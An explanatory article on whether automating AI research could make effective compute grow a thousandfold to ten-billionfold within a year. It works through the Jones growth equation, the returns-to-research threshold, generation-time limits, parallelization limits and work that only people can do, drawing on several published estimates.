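# Super-exponential AI progress from automated AI research, and the claim of a 10^3 to 10^10 scaleup within a year

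## What the claim says and how a scaleup is measured

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so each improvement brings the next one sooner. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an acceleration in which years of advances happen in months or less, and contrasts it with the fast but largely steady progress of the last few years. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural network research, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI systems.

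One version of the claim is that if AI systems become able to do every task in AI research at least as well as the human staff, the "effective compute" behind AI would grow by a factor of between a thousand (10^3) and ten billion (10^10) over the following year or so. Growth on that scale would leave governments, companies and safety researchers very little time to react, so some people want to plan for this case first.

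### Effective compute

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the system performs well. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and researchers call that amount compute. Systems trained with more compute have generally been more capable.

Developers have obtained more compute because chips have improved and companies have bought more of them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, estimates that compute per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, and spending by a factor of about 2.5 a year over the last decade. Together these trends have raised the compute used in the largest training runs about fourfold a year.

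Software is the other source of progress. It includes algorithms, data, training methods, tools and anything else that gets more capability from the same hardware. Researchers measure software progress by fixing a level of performance and working out how much compute a developer needs to reach it. A common example is AlexNet, a 2012 network that recognised objects in photographs. The compute needed to match its score on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled images, has since fallen about threefold a year. Genewein and colleagues report that studies of language models have found similar rates, and that one more recent estimate for modern systems is about sixfold a year. Most of the gain has come from many small accumulated changes, with only a few breakthroughs as important as the transformer, the network design behind current language models.

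Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. By this measure, a developer who needs a third of the compute for the same result is in much the same position as one who kept the old methods and bought three times as many chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold, or one order of magnitude, a year. They multiply three growth factors, 1.5 × 2.5 × 3, and round the result, 11.25, down to ten.

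They call that figure conservative, and it probably is. Repeating the multiplication with the sixfold estimate for software instead of the threefold one gives more than twentyfold. Progress may also have sped up recently. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic from the inside in 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities there are now advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. Tenfold a year is therefore a convenient round number for the recent past, but it may already be too low for the leading companies.

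### Exponential and super-exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its percentage growth rate stays constant, so every doubling takes the same time. Growth is super-exponential when the percentage rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table compares the two. Both columns begin with a doubling that takes 3.6 months, the pace of tenfold annual growth. In the right-hand column, each later doubling takes 30% less time than the one before. The 30% figure is invented to show the pattern.

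| Doublings completed | Total growth | Months elapsed, exponential | Months elapsed, super-exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 4× | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 8× | 10.8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32× | 18.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | about 1,000× | 36.0 | 11.7 |
| 33 | about 8.6 billion× | 118.8 | 12.0 |

The steady process takes three years to complete ten doublings, and the accelerating one takes slightly less than one year. In the bottom row, the accelerating process completes another 23 doublings in about ten days, and the 33rd alone takes less than two minutes. Training runs for leading systems can currently last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, so no real research programme could follow this curve to its end.

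The right-hand column shows hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing. Taken literally, the mathematics reaches infinity at a finite date, which is the original sense of the word "singularity" in discussions of AI. Genewein and colleagues point out that in finite natural systems, frictions usually lower the growth rate long before then, producing an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows where those frictions would set in for automated AI research. The table suggests that once growth is hyperbolic, very little time separates a thousandfold gain from a ten-billionfold one, so the final figure depends mostly on when something slows the process down.

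### The arithmetic of 10^3 to 10^10

A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so a quantity that grows tenfold in a year doubles every 3.6 months. For effective compute to grow a thousandfold in a year, it would have to double ten times, or about once every five weeks. Growing ten-billionfold would take a little over 33 doublings, or one every 11 days. These are averages over the year. If growth accelerates, the early doublings would take longer than the later ones.

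At the recent rate of tenfold a year, a thousandfold gain takes three years and a ten-billionfold gain takes ten. Genewein and colleagues extend present trends and get a factor of 1,000 by about the end of this decade and 10^10 after ten years. The claim is unusual because it has the same growth happen in one year.

The scaleup grows exponentially with the pace of research, so the word "speed-up" can understate it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use AI systems internally, gives an example in which algorithms improve threefold a year and AI assistance doubles the pace of research. The new rate is ninefold a year, because two years of progress now fit into one. By the same logic, an average pace three times the recent one turns tenfold annual progress into 10^3, and a pace ten times the recent one turns it into 10^10. A roughly threefold difference in pace therefore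 produces a ten-million-fold difference in the result.

The tenfold-a-year yardstick includes gains from new chips, but a one-year explosion would leave little time to build any, so software would have to supply nearly the whole gain. If software alone improves threefold a year, 10^3 is a bit more than six years of software progress and 10^10 is about 21 years. At sixfold a year, the figures are roughly four and 13 years. "Three to ten years of progress in one" therefore fairly describes the outcome but understates how much software progress would have to speed up.

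The range is best read as spanning several published estimates, which analysts usually state in years of progress, rather than as one person's forecast. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks full automation could compress four to five years of progress into one, according to a summary of his interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026). If a normal year brings a tenfold gain, that is 10^4 to 10^5, towards the lower end of the range. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden for the research group Forethought, estimates that software could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation before reaching "effective limits", where it can get no more capability from a given amount of hardware. That estimate covers the total gain, however long it takes, but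 Davidson and Houlden also ran simulations to estimate the probability of different speeds.

Other prominent warnings give no scaleup figure. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and formerly led alignment work at OpenAI, gave one such warning in a November 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. By superintelligence he means AI systems much better than humans at almost everything. This is a forecast of capabilities, and converting it into an amount of effective compute would require a further assumption.

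### What the number leaves out

Effective compute is based on a comparison between old software and new. If software has become a thousand times more efficient, the old methods would need a thousand times the compute to match the new ones. An experimenter can check a factor of three by training both versions, but no one has the hardware to run the old methods at the scale needed to check a factor of ten billion. Any figure that large has to come from multiplying many smaller comparisons together.

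The results of those smaller comparisons depend on the scale of the training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers. The mixture-of-experts technique might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. Someone who measured the technique at the larger scale would credit software with a gain that partly required more hardware. If hardware then stopped growing, some of the apparent software progress would stop too. Davidson accepts that this counts against an explosion driven by software alone, but he thinks the effect is small because he expects that companies measure their progress every few months, between runs of similar size. He says this is a guess and asks the companies to publish the data that would settle it.

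Effective compute is also an input, so training a system with a thousand times more of it does not obviously make the system a thousand times as capable. Genewein and colleagues leave open how ability depends on effective compute. If each equal step in ability requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, exponential growth in effective compute produces only linear growth in ability. If ability is proportional to effective compute, it grows exponentially too.

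The word "scaleup" is also ambiguous, because some writers apply it to the AI workforce instead of to training. Once AI systems can do research, a company can run many copies of them and count them as staff. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* calls these "workforces" and predicts that each leading laboratory's will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

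Better software tends to raise both quantities, but either can grow without the other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on tasks that AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Gains in efficiency are like adding more automated researchers. A company could multiply its AI workforce a thousandfold by reducing the compute an existing model needs to run, without making the researchers any more capable. It could also use a thousandfold gain in training efficiency to train one far stronger model that needs more compute to run, and end up with fewer, better researchers. From here on, "scaleup" means growth in effective training compute, and "workforce growth" means growth in the number or output of AI researchers.

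### From Good's argument to software

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

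Good's reasoning implies that machines would keep improving, but not how fast. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, each machine might take longer to design its successor, and progress would continue without an explosion. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff added time to the argument in 1985. Genewein and colleagues credit him with the first discussion of hyperbolic growth in AI self-improvement, through a model in which doubling times shrink.

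More recent work has narrowed the question to software. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether AI systems that improve AI software could set off runaway progress. The stock of hardware would stay roughly fixed, so the explosion could happen without new factories. Chan and colleagues start with software because AI systems are improving quickly at the kind of work that produces software advances, and because a company can use a better system for research almost immediately, while better chips depend on manufacturing and construction that take years. They describe a modern form of Good's mechanism, in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces AI systems that enlarge it again.

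### Automation, acceleration and size

Discussions of the subject often treat as one three claims that each need their own evidence: that AI will automate AI research, that progress will then accelerate, and that the acceleration will be large enough to yield a scaleup of something like 10^3 to 10^10 in a year. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came close to combining them when he announced a change of mind in November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers are at most a couple of years away. He expects their arrival to compress so much progress into a single year that AI systems will match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

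The date when AI research is automated and the speed of progress afterward are largely independent, so evidence that automation will come early is of little help in predicting that speed. In *Automating AI Research* (Import AI, May 2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that he now believes AI research will be automated from end to end. He did not expect this in 2026, but thought that within a year or two a model might train its own successor, at least as a demonstration with a less advanced model. Greenblatt, speaking on the Dwarkesh Podcast, expected full automation around 2030 or 2031, and AI better than people at any job probably within a year after that. His date for automation is later than Patel's, but he still expects a year of fast progress once it happens.

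Automating AI research would not necessarily make AI progress accelerate. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* describes AI improving AI as one positive feedback loop among many and examines when such loops speed up. Engineers have used better computer chips to design better chips for decades, yet compute per dollar has grown at a roughly steady rate. Acceleration depends on whether the added research effort grows faster than the difficulty of new discoveries. Cotra (2026) makes the condition explicit in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, where she writes of METR's findings at Anthropic that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A one-off doubling of the pace would still be a large event, but growth would remain exponential, at a hundredfold per year by the measure above.

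The size of a scaleup depends on how long any acceleration lasts. AI research might speed up sharply for four months, producing a fiftyfold gain, and then run short of data, compute for experiments, or software improvements left to find. That would be an explosion by most definitions, but well short of 10^3. Even a gain within the claimed range might not have the consequences people usually expect. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, grants that full automation could bring rapid exponential growth in AI capabilities, but argues that automating R&D is not enough for superintelligence across all domains.

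## The feedback loop as a growth equation

In 1995, the economist Charles Jones published a model of how researchers add to an economy's stock of technology. Most recent analyses of a software intelligence explosion adapt its equation, in which research effort speeds progress and the difficulty of new discoveries slows it.

### Jones's equation

The Oxford researcher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as:

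dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ is the productivity of each one. Jones was writing about a whole economy, but the same equation can describe a single field. In AI research, A stands for software efficiency.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect it to be lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. They call this the "stepping-on-toes" effect. With λ at 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%.

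The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which economists call "fishing out". Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A. This gives the percentage growth rate, the form that appears in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*:

(1/A) dA/dt = δL^λ A^(−β)

If β is 0, a team of constant size improves technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team's percentage growth halves each time A doubles. For any β above 0, growth stays steady only if the number of researchers keeps rising. This fits the twentieth century, when the number of researchers grew exponentially while economic growth stayed roughly constant.

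The growth rate stays constant when L^λ rises as fast as A^β, which means that A doubles λ/β times each time research effort doubles. This ratio of the two exponents, r, is called the returns to research effort. If r is 2, each doubling of effort quadruples the level of technology. Analysts measure effort cumulatively, as all the work ever done in the field, because doubling a company's staff does not immediately double its technology.

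### Closing the loop

In Jones's model the researchers are people, and better technology produces more of them only slowly, through population growth. Automation makes the link direct. If AI systems do all the research, Ord writes, then L = CA, where C is the amount of compute that runs them. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. Putting CA in place of L gives:

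dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If the stock of hardware is fixed, δC^λ is a constant, c, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A again gives a percentage growth rate of cA^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, so that r = λ/β is above 1, the growth rate rises as software improves and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is 1, the growth rate stays at c and progress is exponential. If r is below 1, software still improves, but its growth rate falls and each doubling takes longer than the last. In general, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the previous one.

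Some papers, including Ord's, use r for the whole exponent 1+λ−β. The threshold for acceleration is r = 1 under either definition, but other values of r differ between them.

### Fizzle and explosion

Eth and Davidson illustrate the condition with a toy model. A laboratory starts with one automated researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of the laboratory's software, so the same chips can run two automated researchers, and four after the next doubling. The pace of growth after that depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

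| Doubling | Automated researchers | Papers and months if difficulty triples | Papers and months if difficulty doubles | Papers and months if difficulty rises by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 4 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 8 papers, 2 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |
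| Value of r | | 0.63 | 1 | 1.71 |

Research gets harder in every column, but in the last one it gets harder more slowly than the workforce grows. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the one before, and the total mathematically reaches infinity after eight months.

Eth and Davidson think the real case could resemble the last column. They compare past growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of researchers and, after allowing for fixed hardware, estimate that r is roughly between 0.5 and 2. That range includes both a fizzle and an explosion, and they call an explosion plausible but not certain.

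Software could improve a lot within a year even if each doubling takes longer than the last. Automated researchers would soon far outnumber human ones, so Eth and Davidson expect a jump in pace before any acceleration begins. They estimate that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and guess that it might start doubling every month or two. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the fifth takes less than five days.

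An r of exactly 1 would normally be a coincidence, but Eth and Davidson suggest that people might keep r near 1 by restricting research when progress seems too fast and relaxing the restrictions when it seems too slow. Lockdowns similarly kept the average number of people infected by each COVID case at about one for long periods in many countries.

### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

In the supplement to their paper, Chan and colleagues set λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 in the equation. These values are averages of central estimates that Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, derived from the history of three subfields of AI. They give an r of about 1.39. λ exceeds β by 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long.

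Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, an estimate of the recent pace of software progress. Reaching ten times that pace takes log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5 doublings. They round this up to nine and add up the times (4.5 months, then 3.4, then 2.6 and so on):

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

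Nine doublings multiply A by 512, or about 2.7 orders of magnitude. With hardware fixed, effective compute grows by the same factor. This growth is one doubling short of 10^3 and takes five months longer than a year. The tenth doubling takes less than two weeks, so effective compute in the model passes 10^3 times its starting level after about 17.5 months.

Most of the growth comes late. In the first twelve months, A grows only about thirteenfold, roughly double what a steady 4.5-month doubling time would produce. In the twelve months ending with the ninth doubling, it grows about 230-fold. On these numbers, a thousandfold scaleup takes more than a year from full automation, but less than a year and a half.

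With a faster start, the same equation would give 10^3 in exactly one year if the first doubling took 3.1 months, and 10^10 if it took 2.9 months. With the one-month start that Eth and Davidson use, A would grow a thousandfold in about four months. Chan and colleagues assume no immediate jump in pace when the workforce is automated, so their calculation is conservative in this respect.

Their λ of 1.40 is generous, however, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, the reverse of stepping on toes. Ho and Whitfill call such a value unrealistic and explain that the data are too thin to estimate the exponents separately, though they hope the ratio is more reliable. The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it does so depends on the gap between them. Keeping the ratio at 1.39 and lowering λ to 1 brings β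 down to 0.72. Each doubling then takes 82% as long as the last, and the pace becomes ten times faster after about 23 months instead of 17. An even lower λ would delay this further.

### What the equation assumes

The substitution L = CA omits human labour, so it holds only after full automation. If people still had to do some of the work, better software would not speed up their part, and the rest of the research might have to wait for them.

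Holding hardware fixed tends to understate growth, since companies would presumably keep buying chips. But the equation also leaves out the compute that researchers need to run experiments. Ho and Whitfill calculate that, under one simple assumption about how much experiments matter, their estimates of r would all fall by two thirds, to below 1.

The assumption that labour grows in proportion to A holds exactly if A measures how efficiently a company can run its AI systems. Existing estimates of r for AI research instead use training efficiency, which yields more capable systems rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion to A, which they call potentially questionable. With their values of λ and β, progress accelerates only if each doubling of A adds at least 65% to effective labour.

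The equation could instead undervalue gains in capability, because a very large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. Ord calls the process in these models an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion". He treats the model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

Eth and Davidson give two reasons for assuming that r is constant. They argue that researchers find the easiest ideas first and that each idea improves software by some percentage, which together would produce a stable ratio. They also point to transistors and solar panels, whose costs have fallen by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, over several orders of magnitude. They admit that a different relationship could overturn their analysis.

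The value of r cannot stay above 1 all the way to the hardware's effective limits. These limits exist because a fixed stock of chips can run only a finite number of different programs. Signals also take time to travel through the hardware, which limits how quickly an improvement can take effect. r could start to fall well before software reaches these limits.

Economists also fitted the equation to economies where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, far from the conditions of an intelligence explosion, which would enlarge the research workforce by orders of magnitude. With λ at 1.40, the equation implies that replacing a few thousand human researchers with a few million automated ones would immediately make progress about 16,000 times faster. Ho and Whitfill think results like this are implausible, because some discoveries have to come in sequence and experiments take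 time to finish, however many researchers there are.

### The objection from diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues against the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The idea requires very fast growth to continue through many rounds of improvement, and he thinks its defenders have given too little reason to expect that.

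One of Thorstad's main reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s it produced less than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, as Moore's law predicts, but only because the industry put vastly more people and money into the work as research productivity fell 18-fold. Thorstad expects AI researchers to face the same difficulty, because ideas become harder to find no matter who is looking for them. Even a slow decline in research productivity would compound over many cycles.

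The growth equation already accounts for diminishing returns through β, and they prevent acceleration only if they are steep enough to push r below 1. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the workforce grows 512-fold over nine doublings while the pace of progress rises about 11-fold, so each researcher contributes about 45 times less to the growth rate at the end than at the start. Progress accelerates throughout, even though this fall in productivity is larger than the chip industry's.

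Moore's law is a weak example for Thorstad's purpose. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 gives about 21 doublings. Research productivity fell 18-fold over that period, so effort had to rise by the same factor to keep up the rate, which is slightly more than four doublings. The ratio implies an r of about five. Forethought gives a similar figure for chip research when it counts all the inputs. People did nearly all of the research, and better chips did not create more people, so progress in chips did not explode.

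Thorstad has answered a version of this reply. When Harris (2024) condensed the paper for the Effective Altruism Forum in *Summary*, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI objected that hyperbolic growth is compatible with strong diminishing returns. Thorstad responded that he had never called diminishing returns a decisive obstacle, since one can always offset them by assuming stronger growth elsewhere. They are one of his five reasons for scepticism, along with bottlenecks, physical limits, the slow growth of intelligence relative to computing power, and the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He wants a positive argument strong enough to outweigh these reasons.

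The r condition only specifies what an argument for the claim must show, which is that r is above 1 and will stay there for long enough. Evidence for the second part is harder to get. Thorstad criticises the philosopher David Chalmers for defending sustained growth with a single comparison, between the computer pioneer Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad calls the argument "local rather than global", because the growth rate at one point on a curve is little evidence of the growth rate elsewhere. An estimate of r from the last decade of AI research has the same weakness.

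Forethought uses world population as an example of r above 1, since the doubling from 200 million to 400 million people took about 1,100 years and the doubling from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion took 40. Thorstad uses the same history to warn against assuming that such acceleration will continue. A 1960 model that extended the trend predicted an infinite population by 2026, whereas the United Nations projections he cites level off at around 11 billion.

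A falling r would delay a large scaleup more than a small one. Suppose that, in the example from Chan and colleagues, β rises in equal steps so that r drops from 1.39 to 1 over the first ten doublings and then stays at 1. The thousandfold gain then takes about 21 months instead of 17.5. The remaining 23 doublings to 10^10 take almost two more years, compared with little more than a month if r had stayed at 1.39.

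A fast start could make up for this. If the first doubling took one month instead of 4.5, the doublings to 10^10 would fit into about ten months, even with the same fall in r. The case for a very large scaleup therefore needs evidence about r, evidence about the pace at the moment of automation, and a reason to believe that software efficiency could double every week for months. That would require AI systems to find, test and deploy each round of improvements within days.

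## Models with generation times, bottlenecks and several industries

In the growth equation, software improves continuously, and every small gain immediately helps researchers find the next one. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new AI system before that system can help build its successor. Several papers from 2026 add such delays to the basic model, along with work that only people can do, limits on how many researchers can usefully work at once, and research in industries such as chipmaking.

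### Growth without an asymptote

In the equation dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β), super-exponential growth is always hyperbolic, so a graph of A approaches a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that this happens because the right-hand side is a power of A. He replaces the equation with dA/dt = f(A), for any function f, and finds that an asymptote requires stricter conditions than super-exponential growth does.

Growth is super-exponential if the percentage growth rate, f(A)/A, rises without limit as A increases. For an asymptote, A must also pass through every level in a finite total time. Each small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the total is:

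t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level A₀ to infinity

If this sum is finite, A reaches infinity at time t*. With f(A) = A log A, the sum is infinite, so A never reaches infinity. The solution is the double exponential A(t) = A₀^(e^t), and its growth rate, log A, itself grows exponentially.

Ord suggests that this could happen if automated researchers learned a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number. He concedes that only a narrow range of functions would produce this kind of growth, and that duplicated work or harder discoveries could easily push growth out of that range. But when each cycle of the feedback loop takes time, super-exponential growth without an asymptote becomes the normal case.

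### Generation time

Ord calls the time one cycle of the loop takes the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations and epidemics. If every generation takes equally long, only a finite number can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount to A, however large, so A cannot reach infinity by that date.

The gains can still be enormous. Suppose A starts at 1 and each generation adds A². In the continuous model, this rule produces a hyperbola. With discrete generations, A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and then more than ten trillion. If each generation took two months, the six steps would take a year.

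Solomonoff's 1985 model instead has a constant gain and a shrinking generation time. AI systems do the research that doubles computing speed, and faster computers make those systems work faster. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so the model goes through infinitely many doublings by then. If every doubling took two years, computers would be only four times as fast after four years.

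Ord generalises this in what he calls the Singularity Theorem. Let T_n be the length of the nth generation and ΔA_n the improvement it brings. A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if both of these hold:

- the sum of all the T_n is finite
- the sum of all the ΔA_n is infinite

Generation times that shrink as 1/n fail the test because their sum, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit. Exceeding one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other, so with these times there is no asymptote even when each generation multiplies A by 2^A. Times that shrink as 1/n^1.01 narrowly pass, and they produce an asymptote even when the nth generation adds only 1/n to A.

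Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall close to zero. If they stop falling while each generation still improves software by the same percentage, growth becomes exponential, though still fast. He therefore expects progress in an explosion to speed up as machines replace people in the loop, then continue exponentially at a steady rate set by machine speed, and finally level off as software approaches its limits.

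### What a gain of 10^3 or 10^10 needs

A scaleup of 10^3 to 10^10 within a year requires only enough generations in that year and enough improvement from each. Because the gain is finite, growth doesn't have to approach a vertical asymptote.

| Generation time | Generations in a year | Gain per generation for 10^3 | Gain per generation for 10^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 4 | 5.6× | 316× |
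| One month | 12 | 1.8× | 6.8× |
| One week | 52 | 1.14× | 1.56× |
| One day | 365 | 1.02× | 1.07× |

At tenfold a year, effective compute grows about 1.8-fold every three months. A company that achieved 1.8-fold growth every month instead would reach 10^3 in a year, and its growth would be exponential throughout. It would need 1.8-fold growth every nine days to reach 10^10.

Double-exponential growth would also be enough for a scaleup of 10^3 to 10^10 within a year. If effective compute started out growing tenfold a year and its growth rate doubled every four months, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3.4 in the first year. If the growth rate doubled every ten weeks, the factor would be about 10^10.

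So Ord's theorem is not an argument against the one-year claim, and Ord says that a constant tenfold speed-up, with a decade of progress every year, would bring many of the same dangers. A minimum generation time is a much bigger problem for the top of the range than for the bottom. If each generation takes three months, a year allows four, and each would have to improve on the last by a factor of about 5.6 to reach 10^3, or about 316 to reach 10^10.

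The theorem also implies that a company could not tell from a few months of rising returns whether its growth has an asymptote, because that depends on the whole curve. Ord suggests that regulators might require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data) and the reinforcement learning that follows.

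### Long training runs

Training may be the hardest part of the loop to shorten. If each run takes three months or more, a company can train at most four leading systems in sequence in a year. More chips would let it train more systems side by side, but some calculations in a run have to wait for earlier ones. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) calls this "serial depth" and notes that compressing it takes technical advances, such as faster-running chips.

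Developers can get round the problem by using some of the efficiency gains to shorten training runs. Suppose, for illustration, that research quadruples training efficiency between runs. A developer who keeps every run at three months completes four in a year and gains a factor of 256. Another developer uses half of each improvement to halve the length of the next run, so the runs take three months, six weeks, three weeks and so on. Each new system still has at least twice the effective compute of the last, and ten runs, which together multiply effective compute by more than 10^3, finish in just under six months.

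This follows Solomonoff's pattern and fails for the reason Ord gives. The tenth run would last about four hours, and researchers would have to find another fourfold improvement in that time. If no run could be shorter than a month, the second developer would finish nine runs in the year and gain a factor of about 87,000, which is well above 10^3 and far below 10^10. That figure also assumes a fourfold improvement every month, when even a high estimate of recent software progress is tenfold a year.

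Developers can also improve a system without training a new one from scratch. They can fine-tune the existing model, which takes much less training, or rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. An AI system might redesign a scaffold in seconds. Ord expects such short improvement cycles to run out of gains quickly if the underlying model stays the same, because they affect only a small part of what makes a system good at research. They could speed up progress between training runs, but probably could not replace the runs for long.

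### Limits on working in parallel

A large workforce can be inefficient even when the loop is short. In the growth equation, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast, which Trammell finds implausible. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, implement and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

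Trammell adds a variable for "parallelization technology", meaning whatever lets researchers divide up their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents is one example. At any moment, the scarcer of the two, researchers or this technology, limits progress. If a company ran a million automated researchers but had tools to coordinate only 50,000, doubling the number of researchers would not speed up progress until the tools improved.

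Progress after full automation then depends on how fast those tools improve. If they keep up with the growth in research effort, whether progress accelerates still depends on whether r exceeds 1. If they improve more slowly than research effort grows, but faster than the technology itself, progress still explodes, though later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. An r below 1 also rules out an explosion in Trammell's model, but exceeding 1 no longer guarantees one.

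A large scaleup could happen even in the least explosive of these cases if automation raised the growth rate far enough. Trammell thinks automation might bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. Copies of an AI system can start with the same knowledge, without the years of education that people need, and can share code and experiment logs. But because they are so similar, they also tend to make the same mistakes. In Trammell's example, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

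Researchers have barely studied how large the jump would be. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem and the same amount of time, and recording when extra agents start to duplicate each other's work. The problem could be, for example, making the small language model NanoGPT train faster. His bound applies only to the number of researchers, so automated researchers could still speed up progress by becoming more intelligent or by developing better "research taste", meaning judgement about which experiments to run.

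### Work that only people can do

Some parts of AI research may remain hard to automate for years. If those parts are essential, they will take up a growing share of the total time as everything else gets faster. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who studied it in services such as live music.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research as a large set of tasks, of which AI can do a share α. However much AI labour a company has, its research capacity cannot exceed:

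L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

L is the number of human researchers. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. At σ = 0, it can't. The paper's baseline is 0.61, taken from an existing model of AI automation. At that value, a company whose AI systems can do 90% of the tasks can reach at most about 370 times its human-only capacity. If they can do 99%, the limit is about 130,000 times. At σ = 0, those limits are only 10 and 100 times.

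The ceiling rises as AI takes over more tasks. Progress can therefore keep accelerating even if α never reaches 100%, provided that two conditions hold:

λη > β and λμ > (1−σ)β

When technology improves by 1%, AI research output per unit of compute rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ%. If η is too low, a nearly fixed supply of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. If μ is too low, the company ends up waiting for its human staff.

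The paper expresses each condition as a ratio that must exceed 1. Its central estimates, based on recent data, are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for task automation. Both conditions hold in 49% of 200,000 simulations that vary the inputs, though the paper warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency is the weaker condition in 80% of the simulations, which suggests that the difficulty of making AI labour more plentiful is a bigger obstacle than hard-to-automate tasks.

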